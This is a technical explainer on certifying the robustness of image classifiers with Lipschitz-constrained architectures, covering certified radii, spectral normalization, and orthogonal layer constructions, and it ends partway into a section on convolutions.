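# Can Architectural Lipschitz Constraints Give Useful Certified Guarantees for Large Models?

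## How does a Lipschitz constant become a guarantee about a prediction?

A Lipschitz-constrained neural network is built with a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. This limit is a single number, the Lipschitz constant. For a classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, knowing this limit makes it possible to prove that changing a given input by less than a certain amount cannot change its assigned class. Computing that amount takes only one run of the network on the input.

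Most of the work so far concerns images. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled image classifiers of this kind to between one and two billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Language models are harder. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of the field, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say they know of no transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with guarantees as large as those for image networks.

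### Adversarial examples

The demand for proofs grew out of a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They tested several image classifiers, including AlexNet, by searching for the smallest change to a picture that would make the network mislabel it. For every picture they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. AlexNet labelled every image in one set of altered photographs "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a pair of pictures that look identical to a person, but the network labels the first "panda" and mislabels the second.

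Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool the network. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy to 0% with chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. A developer who tests a network on noisy pictures therefore learns very little about the worst case.

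*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes to an input can have large effects. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n input values. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The increase grows with n even though each value moves by only ε, and a photograph has many thousands of values. Goodfellow et al. changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by shifting each value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

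### Distance, scores and the Lipschitz constant

Proofs about small changes to an input usually measure the change by Euclidean distance. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. With values between 0 and 1 and 256 possible levels, one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A common test distance for small images is 36/255, about 0.14. Two images are that far apart if they differ by 36 levels in a single value, or by about two thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image. The same distance, spread evenly, is a smaller change per value in a larger image. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one level gives a distance of about 1.5.

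A classifier turns an input x into a list of scores F(x), one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest. (Many networks go on to convert scores into probabilities; the argument here uses the scores before that step.) The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

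‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. In words, the scores never move more than L times as far as the input does. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review, give an equivalent picture for a smooth function with a single output: L is the steepest slope that the function reaches anywhere. Strictly speaking, only the scores can have a Lipschitz constant. The predicted label jumps from one class to another at a boundary, and no finite L can cover a jump.

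Computing L exactly is usually infeasible for a real network, so practitioners use a Lipschitz bound, a number they can prove is at least as large as L. Everything below still holds if the bound replaces L, but a bound larger than L gives a smaller guarantee than L would.

### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose the network classifies x with margin M. How far can the margin fall if someone moves x by a distance r?

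By the definition of L, the whole list of scores moves by at most L·r. Let a be the change in the winning class's score and b the change in the score of some rival. The squared length of the movement is the sum of the squared changes over all the classes, so these two changes alone must satisfy

a² + b² ≤ (L·r)².

The gap between winner and rival shrinks by b − a. Since (b − a)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), (b − a)² is at most 2(a² + b²), and hence at most 2(L·r)². The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·r. It shrinks by this full amount in the worst case, when the winner's score falls by L·r/√2, the rival's rises by the same amount, and no other score changes.

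The winner stays ahead for as long as √2·L·r is less than M. This gives the certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably does not change:

certified radius = M / (L·√2).

Only the runner-up needs checking, because lower-scoring classes start further behind the winner and cannot close the gap any faster.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in essentially this way in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) extends the proof to a family of distances. The factor is √2 for Euclidean distance, 1 when distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and 2 when it is the largest absolute difference.

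The √2 also disappears when a network separates two classes by the sign of one score f(x). The radius is then |f(x)| divided by the Lipschitz bound of f, as Hu and colleagues state it. Tsuzuku and colleagues have a variant for many classes that uses the actual weights of the last layer. If the weights for two classes are similar, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the gap between them is harder to close and the radius can be larger than the general formula gives.

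If a network with L = 1 gives its top class a score of 4.0 and the runner-up 2.5, the margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 1.5/1.414, or about 1.06. On a 32-by-32 colour image with 8-bit values, that includes a shift of nearly five levels in every value at once. If a network with L = 1000 gives the same two scores, the radius is only about 0.001. Two 8-bit images that differ by one level in one value are already 0.004 apart, so this guarantee covers no other 8-bit image. A bound like this, which is true but too weak to be informative about the inputs of interest, is called vacuous.

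The example also shows why a large margin by itself guarantees nothing. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one photograph for two networks. For the first, an ordinary ResNet-56 (a standard image classifier with 56 layers), the margin started at 10.2 and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The second had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. Its margin was thirty times smaller, but its guarantee reached more than three times as far as the distance at which the ordinary network failed. The comparison covers only one photograph and one direction of attack, chosen for illustration.

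The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The radius can be much smaller than that distance because L reflects the fastest the scores change anywhere in the input space, and they may change much more slowly near x.

How much the shortfall matters depends heavily on training. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a small convolutional network after ordinary training, and the median certified radius was 0.012. When they trained the same kind of network to keep its margin large relative to its Lipschitz bound, the median rose to 1.02. The perturbations they used to fool the ordinary network had a median size of 0.97, so on a typical input the second network was certified against any change of that size.

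### Clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy

A certified radius applies to a single input, so researchers compare whole networks by their results on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy, or CRA, is the share that it classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size. CRA falls as that size grows, so a CRA figure is meaningful only when the size is given.

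Users want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of the stated size. CRA is a lower bound on it. Every input counted towards CRA is proven robust. An input without a large enough certificate may also be robust, because the certificate can understate the distance to the boundary, but it counts as a failure in CRA.

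Attacks supply a limit from the other side. If an attacker flips a prediction, that input is certainly not robust; if the attacker fails, a better attacker might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, report both limits for a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

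| Measure, averaged over five training runs | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.33% |
| Accuracy under a standard gradient attack, distance 36/255 | 67.66% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, same distance | 65.13% |
| CRA, same distance | 59.16% |

The true robust accuracy lies between 59.16% and 65.13%. The stronger attack lowered the upper figure by two and a half points, and a better attack could lower it further. No attack within that distance can push the accuracy below 59.16%. The six-point gap consists of images on which the attacks failed but for which there is no proof of robustness.

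A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a picture of a cat "dog", the formula still gives a valid radius within which the label will stay "dog". Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer at the moment of prediction, and that no current method comes close to that. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so its predictions are stable at any distance even though it is useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method drifts towards such constant functions if the user asks for an extremely large radius.

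CRA avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions, which is possible because the test set has labels. Inputs in deployment have no labels, so an operator who sees a radius of 1.06 next to a prediction learns nothing about whether the prediction is right.

The usefulness of the guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Szegedy and colleagues observed that two photographs of the same object from different viewpoints can be far apart in Euclidean distance. When they are, a certificate for the first does not cover the second.

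### Other defences, and what "architectural" means

Adversarial training is the best-known alternative. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on attacked inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. This large gain comes with no proof, and the figure holds only for the attack they used. Defences without proofs have a poor record. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that many of the defences in papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were found inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. Robustness and provability are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. With a simple linear classifier, we can always calculate the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary,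 but that distance may be tiny.

Formal verification gives proofs. A verifier encodes a trained network, an input and a distance as a system of constraints, and a solver searches for a perturbation within that distance that changes the prediction. If a complete search finds none, the prediction is robust within that distance. For ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Faster verifiers solve a relaxed version of the problem and sometimes return "unknown".

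Randomized smoothing certifies a model by taking a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. It works with any model and scales well, but its proof holds only with high probability. Every certified prediction also takes many forward passes (runs of the network from input to output), and higher confidence requires more copies. A Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass, and its guarantee is deterministic. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) rate it the fastest deterministic method at prediction time in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*.

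In the architectural approach, the designer bounds L by building the network from layers that cannot amplify a difference between two inputs, whatever weights training gives them. Such layers are called 1-Lipschitz. A chain of them is also 1-Lipschitz, because the Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of its layers' constants. The designer therefore knows before training that L is at most 1, and the same bound applies to every input. The alternative is to train a network in the usual way and then try to work out its Lipschitz constant. With L fixed by the architecture, only the margin varies between predictions, and the forward pass already computes it.

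The construction fixes only the Lipschitz constant in the formula's denominator. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins may give valid certificates with radii close to zero.

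## Why is the bound on an ordinary network useless, and what does spectral normalization change?

Ordinary image networks also have finite Lipschitz constants, and an upper bound on the constant is easy to compute. The bound is usually so large that the certified radius it gives is close to zero.

### Why the bound grows with depth

A simple network alternates between linear layers and activation functions such as ReLU. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. Suppose two inputs are a distance r apart. After a first layer with Lipschitz constant L₁, the outputs are at most L₁·r apart, and after a second layer with constant L₂, they are at most L₂·L₁·r apart, so the constants multiply.

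The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. A matrix stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions by factors called singular values, and the spectral norm is the largest of these. The bias doesn't affect the constant because it shifts all outputs equally. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

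The product of the layers' spectral norms can be huge even when each norm is modest. Twenty layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each have a bound of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Even with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 0.002, too small to cover any other 8-bit image.

### Why the product is loose

The true constant may be far below the product. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, written diag(2, 0.5), and the next might do the opposite, diag(0.5, 2). Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product would equal the true constant only if both layers stretched the same direction most.

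Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimated the effect of this misalignment in an idealized network where each matrix has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions are random. Each activation between two layers can pass a signal on or reduce it. Even the combination of activations that transmits the most carries only about 1/π of one layer's strongest output into the next layer's most sensitive direction. A network with five linear layers has four pairs of adjacent layers, so the product is about π⁴, or roughly 100, times too large. Trained layers are not random and usually have several large singular values, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the largest improvement one could hope for.

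Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical. A ReLU network behaves like a single matrix as long as the same units stay switched on, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices that can occur. A network with 20 units has up to about a million on-off patterns, and one with 100 units has up to about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. Luo and colleagues cite a result that no efficient method can even approximate it well in general, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems.

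### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

A better bound has to consider the layers together. The best-known method of this kind is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from the fact that the slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1. If switching from one network input to another changes a ReLU unit's input by d and its output by e, then e lies between 0 and d, so e·(d − e) ≥ 0.

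Now suppose someone finds a number t and a non-negative weight λᵢ for each unit i such that

‖change in output‖² − t·‖change in input‖² + Σ λᵢ·eᵢ·(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≤ 0

whatever values the changes take. The sum over units cannot be negative, so the first two terms together must be zero or less. Hence the output never moves more than √t times as far as the input, and √t is a Lipschitz bound. Finding the smallest possible t is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard solvers handle reliably at small sizes. All the weight matrices appear in the same inequality, so a stretch in one layer can cancel against a shrink in the next.

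*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) explains that the work of computing the bound grows with the cube of the number of activation units, so doubling the units multiplies the work by eight. Using the bound during training is harder still, because the problem stops being convex once the weights can also change. The paper reformulates the problem to allow training and tests the result on handwritten digits. An ordinary network had a bound of 140.6 and an accuracy of 96.5%, while the constrained network had a bound of 9.8 and an accuracy of 97.1%.

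For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues split the problem into one condition per layer and check each condition only on a small random subspace. They could then train a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on ImageNet in about 1,500 seconds with 5.4 GB of memory. A competing semidefinite method took about 29,600 seconds and 117 GB. But the shortcut gives up the main advantage of LipSDP, because their theorem shows that the best solution of the layer-by-layer problem is the ordinary product of spectral norms. Training also enforces the conditions only through a penalty, and they hold for the full matrices only with high probability, so a deterministic guarantee would still require bounding the spectral norms of the finished weights.

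The ResNet-18 ended with a bound of 65,464 and an accuracy of 63%. At that bound, certifying an image at a distance of 36/255 would require a margin of about 13,000. For comparison, the ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted had a margin of 10.2 on their example photograph.

### Power iteration and spectral normalization

A more direct approach is to keep every factor in the product at 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, did this by dividing each weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W):

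W̄ = W / σ(W).

Every normalized matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the product is 1 at any depth.

Normalizing a network after training would not improve its certified guarantees. In a ReLU network without bias terms, it only rescales the scores, which leaves the certified radius unchanged. Normalizing throughout training helps because the optimizer has to find weights that separate the classes within the norm limit.

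This requires σ(W) at every training step, and a full calculation of the singular values would be slow. Miyato and colleagues used power iteration instead. It starts with a random vector u and repeats two operations:

1. Multiply u by the transpose of W and scale the result to length 1. Call it v.
2. Multiply v by W and scale the result to length 1. This is the new u.

The estimate of σ(W) is the length of Wv before scaling. Each round increases v's component in the direction W stretches most, relative to its other components, until v points almost entirely in that direction. For diag(2, 0.5), starting with a vector with equal coordinates gives an estimate of 1.458. One round raises it to 1.996 and a second to 1.99999. The estimate approaches the true value of 2 from below, so stopping early understates the norm, which can make a certificate false.

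Weights change only slightly between training steps, so Miyato and colleagues kept u from one step to the next and found that one round per step was enough. Most of the norms they measured stayed within 0.05 of 1, though two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. These errors did little harm because they wanted stable training rather than proofs. They were training generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

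### Convolutions

Most layers in image networks are convolutions. A convolution slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix, but the matrix is far larger than the kernel. A layer that maps 64 channels of 32-by-32 values to 64 channels of the same size with a 3-by-3 kernel has only 36,864 kernel weights, but its matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns.

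Miyato and colleagues worked with a much smaller matrix. They rearranged the kernel so that each row holds all the weights for one output channel, which gives 64 rows and 576 columns in this example, and divided by the spectral norm of that. (Brau and colleagues describe the method as dividing by the norm of the full convolution, but the original paper specifies the rearranged kernel.)

The norm of the rearranged kernel differs from the layer's true norm because it limits how much the layer can amplify one patch of the image, and neighbouring patches overlap. With a 3-by-3 kernel, each input value belongs to nine patches, so the true norm can be up to √9 = 3 times larger.

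A kernel with one channel and all nine weights equal to 1/3 reaches this limit. Rearranged, it is a single row with norm 1, so normalization does not change it. But if every pixel of an image has the value c, each output is 9 · c/3 = 3c (assuming that the image wraps around at its edges). Ten such layers with ReLU between them would amplify a uniform brightening 59,049 times, although every rearranged kernel has a norm of exactly 1.

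Miyato and colleagues note that the norm depends on the stride (how far the kernel moves each time) and the padding (what happens at the edges), and say the difference is at most a fixed factor. A fixed factor per layer is harmless for stabilizing training, but in a certificate these factors multiply across layers.

Scaman and Virmaux estimate the true norm without writing out the large matrix. They run power iteration on the convolution, using the automatic differentiation that every deep-learning library provides to multiply by the transpose. For convolutions that wrap around, Brau and colleagues describe using the Fourier transform to split the operation into one small matrix per spatial frequency. The largest spectral norm among those matrices is the norm of the convolution. For the kernel of thirds, the largest value occurs at frequency zero, where the weights add up to 3.

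### Why a penalty proves nothing

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, aim at a stronger property. They push all the singular values of each matrix towards 1, which makes the layer orthogonal, and do so by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I, in which case the layer preserves every distance.

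Training, however, minimizes the sum of the penalty and the classification error. If a larger weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, the weight grows. Every layer could settle at a spectral norm of 1.1, which gives a bound of 6.7 over twenty layers. Luo and colleagues write that the penalty ensures a norm of at most 1, but that is true only if the penalty reaches zero.

In practice the penalty may stay well above zero. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, showed that the penalty changes a singular value s by β·s·(1 − s²) at each step, where β is typically 0.0003. At that rate, a singular value of 0.5 would rise to only about 0.506 after 50 steps, even if the classification error had no effect on it. They also found that Parseval networks trained on handwritten digits benefited from the penalty, although their matrices could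 be far from orthogonal.

A developer can still get a valid Lipschitz bound by computing an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm after training and multiplying these bounds. The proof depends on that calculation, and the penalty only makes a small Lipschitz bound more likely.

### Signals that fade with depth

Spectral normalization limits each layer's spectral norm, apart from errors in estimating it, but the product of these norms can still be a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A bound of 1 is small enough to be useful, but if the network's scores never change that fast, its margins will be small and so will its certified radii.

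Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value also shrinks all the others. Singular values of 2 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.25. If a signal lies along the weaker direction in ten such layers in a row, about one millionth of it remains. The gradient, which describes how the output responds to small changes, can shrink in the same way as training computes it backwards through the layers. In a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers the gradient can never grow, and every layer that shrinks it leaves less for earlier layers. Researchers call this gradient attenuation. Spectral normalization allows all the singular values to equal 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens.

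ReLU causes further losses, because a unit that is switched off passes on no gradient. The absolute value function |x| shows the consequence. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz. The usual way to build it is

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two results. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. Normalizing both norms to 1 leaves a network that computes |x|/2, whose steepest slope is 1/2 even though the bound allows 1.

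Rearranging the weights cannot fix this. Anil and colleagues proved that if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the activation is ReLU or a similar function applied to each value separately, and the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, then the network is linear. The gradient's length is at most a product of factors, none larger than 1, so a length of 1 requires every factor to be 1. That is possible only if every ReLU unit that affects the output is on. A ReLU that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so the network reduces to a product of matrices. The theorem covers plain stacks of layers. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, can escape the restriction.

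### Sorting instead of cutting off

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax and turns a pair (a, b) into its larger and smaller value. Because sorting only reorders the values, the output has the same norm as the input, and the gradient keeps its norm when it passes back through the activation. Sorting is also 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never moves two inputs further apart, though it can bring them closer together. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) give the same result.

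With MaxMin, a network can compute the absolute value within the limit. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer multiplies these by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds them, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of exactly 1.

The difference grows in higher dimensions. Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on a task whose best solution is a cone with slope 1 everywhere. A perfect solution scores 1, and a network that cannot reach that slope scores less.

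| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anil and colleagues chose the task to expose this weakness, and classifying images does not require a slope of 1 everywhere. The effect was milder when they trained classifiers on handwritten digits with a Lipschitz limit of 10. The ReLU network's steepest slope was only about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to the limit. Sorting the whole layer worked best on the cones, but they report that it is often harder to train than MaxMin. With suitable code, MaxMin can run as fast as ReLU.

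Changing the activation is not enough, because the weight matrices can still shrink the signal. Anil and colleagues separated the two effects by training networks to tell real images of digits from generated ones. They scored each network by the difference between its average outputs on the two sets, so a 1-Lipschitz network scored higher if it used more of its permitted slope. With spectral normalization, ReLU scored 0.95 and MaxMin 1.36. When all the singular values of the weight matrices were held close to 1, ReLU scored 1.40 and MaxMin 2.16.

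Holding the singular values at 1 need not limit what such a network can compute. Anil and colleagues proved that if the weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, each matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Their experiments used fully connected layers, where the weight matrix is available directly. In a convolution, the singular values that must equal 1 are those of the very large matrix that the kernel defines.

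## How are layers built that cannot amplify a perturbation?

In ordinary training, the optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight matrix, and an orthogonal matrix generally doesn't stay orthogonal after this step. Most designers of 1-Lipschitz layers therefore let the optimizer change a matrix of free parameters, and compute the layer's weights from it with a formula whose result always has a spectral norm of at most 1. Any optimizer works, because the gradient passes back through the formula. LipNeXt, the billion-parameter architecture, instead uses an update rule that keeps the weights themselves orthogonal.

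### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

In two dimensions, the orthogonal matrices are the rotations and the reflections. Several formulas produce them from a skew-symmetric matrix, which is a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix B gives one, since B − Bᵀ is always skew-symmetric. Trockman and Kolter used the Cayley transform:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The matrix I + A is always invertible, because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary and so I + A has no zero eigenvalue. Since Aᵀ = −A, we have QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The two middle factors commute, so the product simplifies to QᵀQ = I.

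If A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], with the rows in inner brackets, then I − A = [[1, −1], [1, 1]], and the inverse of I + A is half of that matrix. Their product is [[0, −1], [1, 0]], a rotation by 90 degrees. For A = [[0, a], [−a, 0]], the angle is 2·arctan(a), so a = 10 gives about 169 degrees and no finite a gives 180. The Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, which also rules out every reflection. Trockman and Kolter could reach these cases by multiplying the transform's output by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s, but random choices of signs did not improve their results.

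The matrix exponential also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For the same A, the matrix exponential gives a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees. It can also produce half turns, but still not reflections. Its infinite series has to be cut off in practice, and stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 11.8%. Singla and Feizi built their Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC) on this series in 2021. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) report in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that SOC scales A to a spectral norm of 1 and uses 5 terms during training and 12 at prediction. For the A above, 12 terms leave an error below one part in a million.

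Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, start from an unrestricted matrix V and compute its polar factor:

W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V.

This sets all the singular values of V to 1 without changing its singular vectors. An orthogonal V maps to itself, so the method can produce every orthogonal matrix. Multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't change the result. With the exponential, small parameters give a matrix close to the identity, and training usually keeps parameters small. Xu and colleagues argue that this biases SOC, which uses the exponential.

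The most computationally demanding part of LOT is the inverse square root, which it approximates by repeated matrix multiplication. Each round changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four rounds. Several other layers use an older algorithm by Björck and Bowie that has the same effect. Brau and colleagues point out that each round of this algorithm is a gradient step on the Parseval penalty. These steps use a strength of 0.5, compared with the 0.0003 typically used in Parseval training, and they minimize only the penalty.

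Cholesky decomposition avoids computing a matrix square root. It factors VVᵀ into LLᵀ, where L is triangular, with zeros above its diagonal. Setting W = L⁻¹V then gives WWᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. Because L is triangular, solving LW = V for W is quick.

The BRO layers of Lai and colleagues use a block reflector:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Here V has fewer columns than rows. The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of V span, so W reverses the part of the vector inside that space and keeps the rest. Reversing that part twice restores the original vector, so W is its own inverse. With the single column (1, 1), W is [[0, −1], [−1, 0]], a reflection that neither the Cayley transform nor the exponential can produce. A single reflector cannot produce a 90-degree rotation, because that rotation is not its own inverse. Computing the inverse in the formula takes little computation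 when V has few columns. With 64 channels and eight columns, for example, the matrix to invert is 8-by-8.

All these formulas need adjusting when a layer changes the number of channels. A matrix with more outputs than inputs can still preserve the length of every vector, but one with fewer outputs must shorten some vectors, so a designer can at most require that it never lengthens any.

### Rescaling the columns

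Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, gave up exact orthogonality and looked for a quick way to guarantee a norm of at most 1. Their AOL layer multiplies each column of a free matrix P by its own factor. The weights are W = PD, where D is diagonal and

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entries of PᵀP are the inner products of the columns of P, so a column that is long or overlaps heavily with others gets a small factor.

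The proof takes two lines. For any vector w,

‖Pw‖² ≤ Σᵢⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ |wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ Σᵢ (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ) wᵢ²,

because |wᵢ||wⱼ| is at most half of wᵢ² + wⱼ². Setting w = Dv cancels the sums in brackets and leaves ‖PDv‖² ≤ ‖v‖².

For P = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], PᵀP is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], with row sums of 2 and 3. Dividing the first column by √2 and the second by √3 gives

W = [[0.707, 0.577], [0, 0.577]].

The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 1 and 1/6, so the singular values of W are exactly 1 and about 0.41. Spectral normalization of the same P would give 1 and 0.38, and the polar factor would give 1 and 1. AOL can shrink larger matrices more than is needed to keep the spectral norm at or below 1. For example, if three columns have length 1 and their inner products are all −0.4, AOL rescales them to a matrix with a spectral norm of only 0.88.

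Hu and colleagues print the exponent as −1 in their summary of earlier work, but with that exponent the layer would not be 1-Lipschitz. For example, if P is 0.1 times the identity matrix, the layer would amplify every perturbation tenfold.

The bound is tight when the columns of P are orthogonal. Matrices with overlapping columns produce a narrower range of outputs, which makes it harder to reduce the training loss. Prach and Lampert found that training therefore moves the weights towards being nearly orthogonal, although nothing explicitly enforces this. After training, the developer multiplies D into P once, and the layer then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

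### Layers with the activation inside

Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced the Convex Potential Layer (CPL), which adds a correction to its own input:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here σ is ReLU and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. The Lipschitz bound for a sum is normally the sum of the bounds for its parts, but the minus sign and the reuse of W allow a smaller bound here. The slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the derivative of f is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀSW, where S is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

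With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), or −|x|. Anil and colleagues proved that a plain stack of ReLUs and matrices with norms of at most 1 cannot compute this function.

CPL obtains ‖W‖ by power iteration, and an estimate that is 1% too low can push an eigenvalue to −1.04, so the layer could amplify a difference by 4%. The SDP-based Lipschitz Layer (SLL), which Araujo and colleagues (2023) derive in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoids the estimate. It replaces 1/‖W‖² with a separate factor for each hidden unit:

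1 / Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ.

This is the AOL bound with learnable positive weights qᵢ. The exponent is −1 here because the layer applies W twice.

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer (2023) places the activation between two different matrices:

f(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Ψ is a learnable diagonal matrix. The Cayley transform produces A and B together as two blocks of one orthogonal matrix, so making one larger forces the other to shrink. Prach and colleagues left this layer out of their main comparison in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) because it trained badly in their architecture. The technical appendix reports a gradient norm of 0.18 at the last layers but only 0.0000003 at the first convolution, so the early layers hardly learned.

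### Why convolutions are harder

All of these formulas apply directly to a fully connected layer. Applying them to the very large matrix of a convolution would normally produce a matrix that is no longer a convolution with a small kernel.

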